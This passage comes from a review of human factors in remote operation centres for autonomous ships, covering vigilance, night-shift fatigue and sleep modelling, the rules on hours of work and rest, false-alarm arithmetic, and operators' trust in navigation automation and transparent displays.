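The chimes did not significantly change performance or attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some participants were already looking at the screen and wondered why they were being told to pay attention. Since the group was rarely distracted, the chimes had little to improve.

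Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that prompts may help people who are often distracted, because the least attentive participant scored above the group average with chimes and below it without them. But his score was lower with chimes than without. The session with chimes was his first, so his results alone can't separate the effect of the chimes from the effect of practice. A better design might sound a prompt only when the operator has not looked at a ship for some time.

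Extra work might also relieve boredom, and the MIT participants made some for themselves without being asked. In Hart's analysis, people who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets more effectively. However, each additional percentage point of busy time was associated with a drop of 0.64 percentage points in the time the vehicles tracked targets, which the automation did better when left alone. A bored operator who keeps adjusting a ship's route could similarly disrupt a good plan. Preparing the next port call would be a safer way to keep busy, if it is easy to interrupt.

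Asking operators questions about the traffic also gives them something to do that doesn't involve the controls. Badea and colleagues cite an air traffic control study in which regular questions reduced the peak in workload when the automation failed but did not improve manual control afterwards. Porathe suggests mixing the work so that each operator's shift includes port entrances and busy waters as well as open-ocean passages. This would break up the monotony with real tasks, but nobody has tested whether it preserves vigilance.

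### Simulated events

Airport security staff have a similar problem, because they search thousands of bags and rarely find a weapon. Some airports project fictional weapons onto the X-ray images. Badea and colleagues cite evidence that frequent and varied fictional threats improve detection.

In a simulated air traffic control experiment, sixteen people, mostly students and researchers without professional training, supervised automated flights for 67 minutes and reported anything abnormal. Half of them also had to guide a few fictional flights around the real ones. The automation then failed, the fictional flights disappeared, and everyone had to control the real traffic manually for about 12 minutes.

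The group with fictional flights reported more concentration and less boredom. Its members also clicked at a steadier rate before and after the failure, which may mean they were more engaged beforehand. But they did not respond significantly faster to the failure alert or control the traffic better, and some found the fictional flights distracting.

The experiment could not show an improvement in detection, because all 16 participants found all seven abnormal events. Five of the eight participants with fictional flights reported problems that did not exist, compared with one of the eight without fictional flights. The fictional flights may have made participants more willing to report problems, but with groups this small, a difference at least as large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

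An ROC would have to prevent an exercise from affecting a real ship. If an operator steers a real ferry away from a fictional boat, the ferry could end up in the path of a real boat. Marking the boat as fictional avoids this, but then the company can't test whether the operator would notice an unmarked boat. Airport screeners learn that a weapon is fictional only after reporting it. An ROC could also wait until the operator reports a boat before revealing that it is fictional, if it ran the exercise in a separate simulation or a replay of recorded traffic while a colleague watched the real ships.

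### An operator summoned by alarm

Porathe questions whether the operator needs to watch continuously. In Porathe's concept, the operator may be idle for a long time until an alarm calls them to their workstation. A display designed for "quickly getting into the loop" then shows what is happening, the weather around the ship, the automation's planned action and the time left before it acts. The operator can let it proceed, choose another action with a click or take manual control.

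The automation also needs an estimate of how quickly the operator will answer. Porathe proposes *operator readiness levels*, each with a maximum response time. Someone following one ship into port might have to respond within seconds, while someone responsible for several ships in mid-ocean might have minutes. If the operator does not answer in time, the ship carries out its own safe action.

Replacing continuous watching with alarms makes sense for problems that the automation can detect, but it doesn't help with those the automation misses, which are the ones that require a takeover. Suppose the automation detects 95 of 100 hazards, and an operator watching continuously would notice three of the other five when fresh but only one after an hour. Relying on alarms then loses between one and three detections per 100 hazards. A designer must weigh that loss against the benefit of having a rested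 operator for the other 95, and nobody has measured either for ships. Porathe's paper sets out a concept and includes no experiment.

Some problems also develop through events that seem harmless individually. Porathe reports that the diesel generators on the cruise ship Viking Sky raised 18 low-oil alarms in four hours one morning in March 2019, each of which cleared within seconds. That afternoon the generators shut down in a storm, and the ship drifted to within a ship's length of grounding. An operator summoned separately for each alarm might have found a normal reading every time. Having a crew on board did not prevent the shutdown either, since the engine crew acknowledged the alarms and the voyage continued. A display that counts repeated alarms would help both on-call operators and those who monitor continuously.

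MAIB's remark about watchkeepers who are reluctant to use alerts is also relevant to remote supervision. A bridge officer who does without an alert can still look out of the window, but an operator who is away from the workstation depends completely on the alarm.

Regular checks are a compromise between continuous watching and waiting for an alarm. Suppose two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, and the radar first shows the other ship at 12 nautical miles. They would meet in 24 minutes. An operator who checks every 15 minutes would have at least 9 minutes left, compared with the 6 minutes 16 seconds needed in the earlier time budget. But if a small boat with the same closing speed becomes visible only at 3 nautical miles, they would meet in 6 minutes, and the operator could miss the whole encounter between two checks.

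## Fatigue, night work and shift length ashore

An alarm can end an operator's boredom at once but can't make up for lost sleep. Ships sail around the clock, so some operators have to work at night. Moving the watch ashore lets a company choose new working hours and operators sleep at home, but they must also commute.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Sleep researchers usually explain sleepiness with a two-part model that Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. *Sleep pressure* builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The *body clock* runs on a cycle of about 24 hours, whether or not the person has slept. It promotes wakefulness most strongly in the evening and most weakly in the last hours of the night.

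During a normal day the body clock offsets much of the rising pressure to sleep, which is why most people are still fairly alert at 8 p.m. after 13 hours awake. Someone who stays up until 5 a.m. has even higher sleep pressure and almost no help from the clock. After a night shift, the operator goes to bed tired, but the clock soon begins to promote wakefulness, so daytime sleep tends to be short. Light can shift the clock, but slowly, and a few night shifts in a row are rarely enough.

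In a common version of the model, sleep pressure S runs from 0 to 1. If S₀ is the pressure at the start and t the number of hours since then,

awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: S = S₀ × e^(−t/4.2).

An operator who sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. every night wakes with a sleep pressure of 0.09 and goes to bed with 0.62. If the operator works a first night shift without napping beforehand, the pressure reaches 0.73 by 5 a.m. A nap from 6 to 9 p.m. lowers the 5 a.m. figure to 0.51, about the same as at 6 p.m. on an ordinary day. The operator would still be sleepier than at 6 p.m., because the body clock is near its low point at 5 a.m.

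Time on task also causes fatigue, even in a rested operator, as the vigilance decrement shows. A break can relieve this fatigue, but it doesn't lower sleep pressure, so an operator who returns from a walk at 5 a.m. may feel fresher for a while and still be short of sleep.

### Six hours on, or eight or twelve ashore

On ships with two watchkeeping officers, each often works six hours on and six hours off, day and night. An ROC is more likely to use shifts of eight or twelve hours. The table compares the time available for sleep under these schedules. For operators ashore, it assumes an hour's travel each way and two more hours for meals, washing and everything else. For officers at sea, who don't travel to work, it assumes one hour in each rest period for meals, washing and everything else.

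| Schedule | Time off between duties | Time left for sleep | Duty between midnight and 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sea, 00:00–06:00 and 12:00–18:00 | 6 hours, twice a day | 5 hours, twice a day | 6 hours |
| At sea, 06:00–12:00 and 18:00–24:00 | 6 hours, twice a day | 5 hours, twice a day | None |
| Ashore, 22:00–06:00 | 16 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Ashore, 19:00–07:00 | 12 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours |

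The officers at sea have ten hours a day for sleep, which is more than the operator on a twelve-hour shift has, but never more than five hours in a row. The officer who works from midnight also has to get some of that sleep in the evening, when the body clock makes sleeping hardest. Both officers work 84 hours a week for as long as they are aboard.

Staff ashore work the same number of nights on eight-hour shifts as on twelve-hour shifts. If six employees share one workstation, as in Yoo and Kim's staffing calculation for vessel traffic services, each works about 61 nights a year on either schedule. Each travels to work about 183 times a year on eight-hour shifts and about 122 times on twelve-hour shifts. Longer shifts also reduce handovers from three a day to two, so there are fewer occasions when someone could forget to pass on information, such as the presence of a fishing boat.

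A twelve-hour night shift has four more hours of work than an eight-hour one and leaves four fewer hours to recover. Travel shortens the recovery time further. An operator who lives 90 minutes away has seven hours left for sleep instead of eight, and has to drive home after a night awake. An officer at sea only has to walk to a cabin, though noise and the ship's motion may disturb their sleep. The eight-hour night shift seems safer for an ROC whose staff live far away, but nobody has compared the two schedules in remote operators.

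### The Wuhan experiment

The most direct evidence on remote operators comes from Wuhan University of Technology. In *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2023) had six male postgraduate navigation students, aged about 25 on average, steer a simulated ship for four hours by day (08:00 to 12:00) and four hours in the evening (19:00 to 23:00). The students did the two sessions on different days and in random order.

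Each participant took a simulated container ship out of the port of Yantian in Shenzhen, followed the coast for two hours and returned. Every half-hour he faced an event such as an encounter with another ship, a beacon to avoid or a change in the weather. After every 25 minutes of sailing, he went to a separate room for five minutes of tests while somebody else watched the simulation. He rated his sleepiness on the Karolinska scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), rated his workload on the NASA Task Load Index, and took three reaction tests. A wristband recorded his pulse throughout.

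| Average | Day | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (1–9) | 2.88 | 4.72 |
| Workload | 35.9 | 43.9 |
| Reaction to a sound | 475 ms | 536 ms |
| Choice reaction | 489 ms | 533 ms |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the difference in reaction time on the simplest test, which required no choice, was not. The average evening sleepiness rating of 4.72 was close to the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was less alert than in the morning but hardly struggling to stay awake.

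The slower choices matter little in themselves, because a ship at 15 knots moves only about a third of a metre in the extra 44 milliseconds. They would matter more if they showed that participants were also slower to notice and understand what was happening. Li and colleagues warned of a greater risk of operating errors, but they inferred this from tests done away from the controls and did not report how well anyone steered.

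Sleepiness rose during the first hour and a half, then levelled off just as participants sailed into a thunderstorm, which could have kept them awake. The levelling off is therefore not a reliable sign of when an operator needs a break. Reactions to sound slowed during the evening session and quickened during the daytime one, while workload showed no clear trend in either.

The heart measurements are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues write that heart rate was higher by day, but their table gives 77 beats a minute by day and 81 in the evening. The table must be right, because the average interval between beats was shorter in the evening. They suggest that changes during the stages of sleep could explain the difference, which is odd because the participants were awake and steering a ship.

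### What the evening session can't show about nights

The "night" session ended at 23:00, before the hours when the body clock makes people sleepiest. Much of it fell when the clock promotes wakefulness most strongly, so the experiment may understate how sleepy operators would be at 4 a.m.

Participants had also probably been awake much longer before the evening session. Li and colleagues do not report when participants got up. If they got up at 7 a.m. on both days, the model gives a sleep pressure of 0.23 halfway through the morning session and 0.58 halfway through the evening one. The experiment can't separate the effect of time awake from that of time of day. Researchers could separate the two by repeating the evening session with people who had slept until mid-afternoon.

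The tests themselves probably reduced fatigue. Participants got up and changed rooms every 25 minutes, a more generous break than most operators would get, so none of them kept the long unbroken watch that ROC managers would want to know about. They also steered one ship and had something to deal with every half-hour. An operator monitoring several ships on a quiet night has less to do and might become sleepy sooner.

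The significance tests used repeated measurements of the same six people. Repetition makes each person's average more precise, but it doesn't show how older operators, women or experienced shift workers would respond. The study is reasonable evidence that young men feel sleepier and react a little more slowly in the evening than in the morning, but it gives no basis for setting a maximum length for a night shift.

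### Fatigue in vessel traffic services

Vessel traffic operators already work through the night ashore. Crestelo Moreno, Soto-López and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems*, studied 23 of them during real shifts at two Spanish centres, Cartagena and Gijón. Morning and afternoon shifts lasted seven hours, and the night shift lasted ten, from 22:00 to 08:00. Operators had no scheduled breaks. They rated their sleepiness from 1 to 7, and their exertion and fatigue from 6 to 20, before, during and after work:

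| Shift | Number studied | Sleepiness before and after | Exertion and fatigue before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 16 | 1.75 → 2.13 | 8.1 → 9.4 |
| Afternoon | 10 | 2.30 → 2.60 | 9.4 → 10.4 |
| Night | 6 | 1.67 → 4.00 | 7.3 → 12.7 |

Both ratings rose much more at night. The night shift was three hours longer, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference. At the morning shift's rate, sleepiness would have risen by about half a point over ten hours instead of 2.3. The body clock and time awake before work probably both contributed. Differences between individuals could also account for part of the result, because there were only six night shifts and most operators were observed on a single shift.

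Operators were least sleepy just before the night shift, so a supervisor who asked them then whether they were fit for duty would have had no reason to send anyone home. The final sleepiness ratings may also understate how tired operators became during the night, because ratings tended to fall at the end of a shift, when operators brought themselves up to date for the handover.

Crestelo Moreno and colleagues tried to measure reaction time with a phone app that sounded an alarm about every 15 minutes. Reaction time had no significant relationship with fatigue, partly because operators had real ships to attend to when the alarm went off. In Gijón, which handles fewer than four ships a day, all but one participant reacted 0.1 to 1.5 seconds more slowly after work. There was no pattern in Cartagena, which handles about 43 a day. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is worth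 following up because an ROC on a quiet night may be more like Gijón.

Sleepiness rose by 0.15 points among operators who usually slept at least eight hours and by 1.1 points among the others. The study's abstract calls the difference significant, but the p-values were 0.07 for sleepiness and 0.11 for exertion and fatigue. Advice to sleep more is sensible on other grounds, but it can't replace a work schedule that leaves time for sleep.

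### Can a sensor detect a tired operator?

A fatigue sensor could in principle warn a supervisor in the middle of the night, when their answer to a question about tiredness at the start of the shift is long out of date. *Investigating an Integrated Sensor Fusion System for Mental Fatigue Assessment* (Monteiro, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of several sensors on 11 men aged 20 to 34. The men steered a simulated ship at 22 knots through a narrow, busy canal for 60 to 90 minutes. The sensors recorded heart activity, muscle activity, body temperature and brain activity (EEG), and four of the men also wore eye-tracking glasses.

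Participants rated their sleepiness before and after the run. The researchers trained a neural network for each person, labelling the first fifth of the recording "low fatigue" and the last fifth "high fatigue". Each network then classified six-second segments it had not been trained on. EEG generally gave the best results, with 99% accuracy for two participants. For one participant, heart, muscle and temperature data together reached 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

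The high figures are weak evidence that the network detects fatigue, because it learned to tell the beginning of a run from the end, and many things besides fatigue change over an hour. The participant gets used to the task, the traffic changes, and electrodes can shift or dry out. Some participants reported a rise of only one point on the nine-point scale. To show that the network detects fatigue, the researchers would need to test it on a second run in which a rested person had been working for an hour or a tired person had just started.

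Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that training the network on self-ratings can introduce bias. They also note that, according to IMO's fatigue guidance, people have trouble recognising their own fatigue. An ROC would also have to record every operator both rested and tired, because the study did not test whether a network trained on one person works for another.

Even an accurate fatigue sensor would produce many false alarms if dangerous fatigue is rare. Suppose operators are dangerously tired in 20 of every 1,000 hours, and a sensor that checks them hourly correctly classifies 95% of tired hours and 95% of fit hours. It would flag 19 of the 20 tired hours, but also 49 of the 980 fit hours. A supervisor could reasonably offer a break after each alarm, but replacing the operator every time would be impractical.

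### Predicting fatigue from the roster

Prediction models use a version of the sleep-pressure and body-clock model to estimate how alert people will be at each hour. Their inputs are the times at which people work and sleep, so they need no electrodes. A manager can use one to compare rosters before anyone has worked them. The earlier calculation, in which a nap lowered sleep pressure at 5 a.m. from 0.73 to 0.51, is a very simple example of such a prediction.

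The model's prediction depends on how much the operator sleeps, which the manager usually has to guess. If the model assumes a three-hour nap but the operator spends those hours looking after children, it will underestimate sleep pressure during the shift. Such models also describe an average person, although people differ a good deal in how well they cope with lost sleep. Researchers would have to record remote operators' errors at different levels of sleep loss before a sleep pressure of 0.73 could be converted into a probability of error.

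For now, a roster model is more useful than a fatigue sensor because it can help remove a bad schedule before it tires anyone. A sensor can only detect fatigue once the operator is already responsible for the ships.

### Which rules on hours of work and rest apply?

The Maritime Labour Convention requires seafarers to have at least ten hours of rest in any 24-hour period. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *FAQ's on hours of work and rest* explain that the 24 hours can start at any moment, so a company can't comply by counting only from midnight to midnight. Six-on, six-off watches meet the daily minimum because they leave twelve hours of rest, even though the longest possible sleep is less than six hours.

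That rule doesn't automatically cover a person in an ROC, because the convention applies to people working on board. *From National Rules to Global Norms*, a study of Chinese and international regulation, notes that both this convention and the STCW Convention, which covers seafarers' training and watchkeeping, emphasise the physical presence of the master and crew. Some legal scholars think governments could adapt such provisions to uncrewed ships by reinterpreting or amending them.

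The MASS Code doesn't specify hours of work or rest. IMO says that minimum staffing should take account of fatigue and provide for "sufficient hours of rest", citing the STCW rules. A flag state may, but doesn't have to, treat an ROC as an extension of the bridge or engine room, so that the STCW watchkeeping provisions apply to remote operators too. The Code itself is voluntary. If one ROC supervises ships from several flag states, each state has to approve its watchkeeping plan. Operators who share responsibility for those ships would in practice probably have to follow the strictest state's rules.

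The gap is partly deliberate. According to Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission with several co-sponsors, IMO's safety committee had agreed that labour and social questions about remote operators belonged to the International Labour Organization (ILO). The draft included, in square brackets, a provision that "consideration should be given" to national labour rules. The adopted Code's chapter on staffing has no such provision. ITF, the international federation of transport workers' unions, reports that a joint ILO-IMO group will discuss seafarers' hours of work and rest, but those discussions may not settle the hours of people ashore.

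National labour law therefore fills most of the gap. In Norway, legislators intended every employee to come under either the Ship Labour Act or the Working Environment Act, according to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *The scope of application of the Ship Labour Act*. The Working Environment Act would presumably cover an operator who works only ashore. The Norwegian oil industry faced a similar question when it began moving work from offshore platforms to control rooms on land. The industry association Offshore Norge's guidelines for these centres, *Anbefalte retningslinjer for arbeid i operasjonssenter på land* (2025), state that land rules apply to their shift work. Companies may exceed nine hours a day only if operations make it necessary and a trade union with the required status agrees. The guidelines don't cover shipping, but they suggest that a manager alone could not decide to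 introduce a twelve-hour shift in a Norwegian ROC.

In the UK, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703* (2024) advises operators of small uncrewed vessels to consider the Working Time Regulations 1998 when they plan shifts. Those regulations generally entitle workers to 11 consecutive hours of rest a day and limit night workers to an average of eight hours in 24. Because the limit is an average, twelve-hour nights can be lawful if there are enough days off. A stricter limit of eight hours in any 24 generally applies to night work that involves special hazards or heavy mental strain. Whether supervising ships counts as such work would depend on the company's risk assessment or an agreement with its staff.

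The MCA also recommends breaks with fresh air and natural light, precautions against screen fatigue, and overlapping watches for a proper handover. If too few qualified operators are available, the vessel should enter a safe state until the company can staff the watch again. A supervisor then doesn't have to keep a tired operator at the desk when a colleague calls in sick, as long as the company accepts the delay to the vessel.

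MCA's definition of an ROC also includes a crewed vessel from which people control an uncrewed one. Two operators doing the same job could therefore work under different rules, with seafarers' rest hours applying to the one afloat and land rules to the one ashore. When an ROC in one country controls ships registered in another, this also raises the question of which state can enforce its rules there. The Norwegian Maritime Authority presents a legal study it commissioned on this question in *Study on jurisdiction for Remote Operation Centres*.

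The seafarers' minimum rest period would be a poor standard to copy ashore because it was written for people who live at their workplace. An operator who has ten hours off and spends two of them travelling has only eight left for sleep, meals and everything else. A company could count travel separately and guarantee a minimum number of hours at home.

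## Trust in automation and in alarms

Even a rested operator must decide many times in a shift whether to trust the automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. A remote operator is vulnerable because software is steering a ship for which the operator may be held responsible. Trust matters most when the automation is too complex to understand fully, and an operator with several ships has little time to study how the automation on each one works.

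### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliance is the operator's behaviour, such as leaving a ferry in automatic mode or accepting a course the automation proposes. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Over-trust leads people to rely on automation beyond its limits (misuse), and distrust leads them to reject automation that would have worked (disuse).

In the encounter with two boats, an operator who trusts the ferry too much sees it stop, assumes it has dealt with both boats and takes control too late. An operator who trusts it too little takes control whenever a boat comes near. Most of those takeovers are unnecessary, and during each one the operator may steer badly and is not watching the other ferries.

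Overreliance on automation and failure to use it both occur at sea. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Lynch cites Barrett-Pink and colleagues (2019), who found that Royal Navy personnel left several automated systems unused because they didn't understand what the systems could do.

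An operator's trust can match the automation's average performance and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a ship's automation detects 99% of small boats in clear weather but only 80% in heavy rain, and that it rains heavily about a fifth of the time. An operator who always expects it to detect 95% has the average right, but trusts it too much in rain and too little in clear weather. This operator's trust lacks what Lee and See call *temporal specificity*, which means that trust changes as the automation's capability changes. Trust has *functional specificity* when it differs between parts of a system, so that an operator can trust the autopilot while doubting the camera.

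### Why a rating and a decision can differ

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but they can't tell from the score what an operator will do. In Lee and See's account, people's beliefs about the automation shape their trust, which shapes what they intend to do. Whether they do it depends on factors such as workload, the time available and confidence in their own skill. An operator may rate a ferry's collision avoidance at 3 out of 7 and still leave it on because two other ferries need help. Another may rate it at 6 and take control because the company blames operators for collisions but not for delays.

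In *Future of maritime autonomy*, a full-bridge simulator study, Palbar Misas and colleagues (2024) found a gap between reported and actual trust. According to Zhang and colleagues, 82.5% of the cadets and 66.6% of the experienced navigators reported only slight trust in their systems, yet many continued to trust compromised ones in the first simulations. Lynch reports that participants took eight minutes on average to stop trusting a faulty system. A ship at 15 knots covers two nautical miles in that time. The simulator setting may explain part of the delay, because instructors had set up the equipment and trainees rarely questioned it. Remote operators might be equally reluctant to question a workstation that a colleague has just handed over.

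People who score high on a questionnaire about their general tendency to be complacent about automation can be better at detecting its failures. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), cited by Lee and See, high scorers detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. A company that rejected applicants for seeming too trusting could therefore lose some of its best monitors.

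Operators' behaviour alone is also an ambiguous measure of trust. In an experiment by Chan and colleagues (2020) that Lynch cites, 70% of navigation officers supervising a radar display failed to notice that the gyrocompass was drifting. They may have trusted the equipment too much, but boredom or fatigue could also explain the result. To find out whether its operators' trust is calibrated, an ROC would have to compare their trust ratings with their decisions, and both with whether the automation was right at the time.

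### Why most alarms can be false

Hazard alarms have the same problem as the fatigue sensor. When hazards are rare, most alarms are false, even if the system is very accurate. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 one-minute periods of a watch over one ship, and the system detects 99% of hazards but also sounds an alarm in 1% of safe periods. About 91% of its alarms will be false.

Out of 100,000 periods, 100 contain a hazard, and the alarm sounds in 99 of them. The other 99,900 are safe, but it sounds in 999 of those too. The share of alarms that are real is

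99/(99 + 999) = 9%.

An alarm described as "99% accurate" sounds for 99% of hazards, but a manager could easily take the figure to mean that almost every alarm is real. The operator needs to know how likely a hazard is when the alarm sounds, which is a different probability.

At these rates, an operator with one ship gets about five alarms in an eight-hour shift, and a real one about every other shift. An operator with six ships gets about 32 alarms per shift, about three of them real. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, that operator spends 63 minutes of the shift on alarms, 57 of them on false ones.

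Under those conditions, it is tempting for an operator to finish the current job before checking an alarm. A two-minute delay usually does no harm, since ten out of eleven alarms are false. But in the earlier example of two ships meeting head-on, the operator had only 1 minute 44 seconds to spare, so that delay would make the manoeuvre too late. Operators might therefore respond more slowly when most alarms are false, but the arithmetic doesn't show by how much. Researchers could measure this in a simulator by varying the share of real alarms and timing the responses.

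The next step is silencing alarms without reading them. An operator with one ship who silenced every alarm would miss no real one in about 62% of shifts. Even when an alarm was real, the other vessel might give way. Checking is still worthwhile, because finding one real hazard takes about 11 checks, or 22 minutes of work, which is little compared with the harm of a collision. But the operator has to do that work now and can't easily tell when it has prevented a collision. A rule against silencing alarms unread doesn't remove the temptation, so reducing the number of false alarms is more effective.

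### The price of a quieter alarm

Engineers can make an alarm quieter by requiring stronger evidence before it sounds, but it then misses more hazards. The table applies the signal detection formulas used earlier for radar echoes. It keeps the alarm's sensitivity the same and changes only its criterion:

| Setting | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed hazards | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
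| Looser | 99.9 | 5,900 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Original | 99 | 999 | 1 | 9% |
| Stricter | 94 | 100 | 6 | 48% |

*Per 100,000 one-minute periods, 100 of which contain a hazard.*

Ferry engineers told Man and Persson that nearly half of their alarms were false, and the stricter setting comes close to that proportion. It removes nine tenths of the original setting's false alarms but misses five more hazards. The stricter setting still leads to more responses to real hazards if the operator answers all of its alarms but would ignore more than about 5% of the original setting's.

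Better detection avoids the trade-off. Suppose the alarm sounds only when two sensors agree, and each sensor performs like the original alarm. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 98 of the 100 hazards and gives about 10 false alarms, so 91% of alarms are real. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because heavy rain can cause errors in both a radar and a camera.

### False alarms and missed hazards

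After many false alarms, an operator stops believing that an alarm means danger and responds late or not at all. An operator whose alarm has missed a hazard watches the radar more closely even when no alarm has sounded, because they no longer believe that silence means safety. Human-factors researchers call acting on an alarm *compliance*, and often reserve *reliance* for relaxing while the alarm is silent.

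With the original setting, there are also 999 false alarms for every missed hazard. An operator who works 183 eight-hour shifts a year with one ship would encounter about one missed hazard a year, and might not notice it if the other vessel kept clear. Daily experience therefore gives operators good reason to doubt an alarm but very little reason to suspect a missed hazard when no alarm sounds, which is dangerous when they need to take over.

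The two beliefs are partly linked. People who lose confidence in one part of a system may start to doubt the rest, as some of the operators Lynch interviewed did.

### What operators said about trust

Lynch interviewed 11 people about trust in uncrewed vessels. Seven were operators and four were experts on developing, testing or certifying such vessels, although the thesis later gives the number without operating experience as five. Six of the operators had between 180 and 600 hours of experience. Everyone discussed the same imagined task, in which an operator in an ROC supervises an uncrewed vessel surveying a stretch of coast in parallel lines.

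Lynch sorted the statements about trust by topic and marked each as positive, negative or neutral. The most common topic, with 83 mentions, was what the displays show; 42% of these mentions were negative and 30% were positive. Of the mentions of technical conditions, such as faults and lost connections, 64% were negative. Participants could no longer check a reading with their own senses, so they wanted several sources to compare, such as a depth sounder and a chart. They also wanted to know how old each piece of information was.

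Unexplained faults were especially damaging to trust. One participant lost much of their trust in a vessel whose thrusters and communications failed at random intervals, because nobody could find the cause. Another said that when the vessel stopped receiving other ships' identification signals, they distrusted everything else it reported except its position. Doubting the other instruments may have been sensible if they shared a power supply or a data link, but otherwise it showed a lack of functional specificity. A third participant trusted the vessel because they had never experienced a fault. That trust may have been well founded, or the participant may have been lucky.

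Steering the vessel within sight helped participants trust it, because they could watch how it reacted to the weather. Several wanted to see it complete its tasks before they relied on it, and wanted time to rebuild trust after a failure. Some also worried about trusting it too much, and one described a "false trust" that develops when an operator seldom questions the system.

The counts of mentions are weaker evidence than the participants' descriptions. Many of Lynch's questions were directly about distrust, suspicion or deceptive information, which invites negative answers, and one talkative person can add many mentions. Two coders initially agreed on 66% of a sample of statements, and on 80% after discussing them. Since the participants were describing past experiences and an imagined survey, the study can't show whether those who voiced distrust would intervene more often. It does identify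 what a display should show to help operators judge a vessel correctly.

### A television, a curved screen and a headset

Designers could also try to make operators feel closer to the ship. Gregor (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Immersion on Situational Awareness and Trust*, tested whether a more immersive display changes trust and situation awareness. The 39 participants, mostly undergraduates, monitored a simulated container ship and four smaller autonomous craft travelling through drifting ice in the Canadian Arctic. Each participant used a television, a curved projection screen and a virtual reality headset, in varying order, for about eight minutes apiece.

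Every two minutes, participants answered a question about the situation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the system to navigate safely. The simulation continued while they answered, and they could look up the information.

The type of display had no significant overall effect on average trust or answer accuracy. In one follow-up comparison, trust was somewhat higher with the television than with the curved screen. Accuracy was highest with the curved screen, but the difference was not significant. Participants took more than twice as long to accept a question with the headset, which probably reflects its controller more than their awareness, because the pointer could be far from the button. Workload was lowest with the television.

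Gregor expected people with better awareness to trust the system less, but found some signs of the opposite. With the curved screen and the headset, participants who gave more correct answers per second tended to report more trust. Participants who found the work more demanding tended to report less trust with all three displays. These correlations don't show what caused what. A confusing display could both increase workload and reduce trust, or people who distrust a system could work harder because they check it more often.

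Gregor recommends curved screens for control centres, partly because trust ratings with them were closest to the middle of the scale. But a middling rating does not necessarily mean that trust was well calibrated. If the simulated ship avoided the ice every time, a rating of 7 would have been more accurate than a 4. Assessing calibration would have required some runs in which the automation failed and a record of whether participants tried to intervene. Gregor also tested ten measures in six overlapping versions of the data, so a few significant differences were likely to appear by chance. The experiment is not a strong reason for an ROC to buy either a curved screen or headsets.

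### Showing what the automation sees, intends and is unsure of

Much of the distrust in Lynch's interviews concerned information that a display could show, such as how old a position is or why a fault occurred. A *transparent* display shows what the automation has detected, its planned action and its confidence level. In the ferry example, "stopped for the first boat, no plan for the second" would be more transparent than "stopped for traffic".

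Higher trust is the wrong goal for explanations, though designers often hope for it. A display that reveals a faulty sensor should reduce trust in whatever depends on that sensor. Lynch cites work by van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) suggesting that operators may also distrust a system that avoids a collision differently from how they would. If the manoeuvre is safe, showing it early could then provoke an unnecessary takeover.

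Zhang and colleagues found that explanations improve understanding more consistently than trust. The effect on trust also depends on how reliable and predictable the system is, whether the explanation helps with the task, and what people expect from earlier training. They conclude that showing reasons and uncertainty improves trust calibration, which is more optimistic than this evidence supports. They also cite Ranjan and colleagues (2025), who noted that most guidelines on trust and transparency are based on experience rather than experiments.

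The few maritime simulator studies in the review that bear on transparency give mixed results:

| Study | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues (2025) | Layers of added information about the automation | No consistent improvement in awareness |
| Nishizaki and Hamanaka (2024) | Spoken prompts about the situation | Better awareness and decisions among novices |
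| Adnan and colleagues (2024) | Radar data with and without a camera picture | A more cautious manoeuvre with the camera |

Madsen and colleagues came closest to testing transparency itself. They measured awareness by pausing the simulation and asking people what had been happening just before. Gregor avoided that method because control-room operators don't need to memorise everything if they know where to find it. A display that keeps the automation's plan in view could therefore help operators without improving their memory of it, and this kind of test might not detect the benefit.

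The other two results are harder to apply to experienced remote operators. Spoken prompts direct a beginner's attention but don't explain what the automation is doing. The camera in the third study showed the surroundings rather than the automation's reasoning, and the review describes the choices of only one operator, who slowed down before turning sharply.

None of the three results shows whether operators relied on the automation at the right times. Vagale and colleagues (2022) used a more suitable method, recording when, why and how operators switched to manual control and then asking them about trust. Zhang and colleagues describe this method but don't report that transparency changed operators' decisions about switching.

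Better evidence on reliance comes from outside shipping. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), participants directed several uncrewed vehicles with software that recommended a plan for each mission. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions. When the software also showed its reasoning and uncertainty, participants chose the right plan more often and trusted the software more. Choosing a plan on a screen resembles strategic or tactical control of ships more than an emergency takeover.

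### Does more explanation add workload?

The main objection to transparency is that it gives operators more to read when they already have too much. Zhang and colleagues warn designers to balance transparency against workload for this reason. Gregor cites Marusich and colleagues (2016), who found in simulations of military command centres that too much information could reduce awareness and trust, even when it was relevant to the task. The operators who took over a small vessel near a divers' flag also preferred a few words to a long explanation.

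In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, however, neither workload nor response time increased with transparency. Lynch points out that withholding an explanation can also create work, because operators who doubt a system may check its data more often than they need to. In the NTNU ferry experiment, the automation's warning was associated with fewer late takeovers, though a short warning is much less to read than a full explanation.

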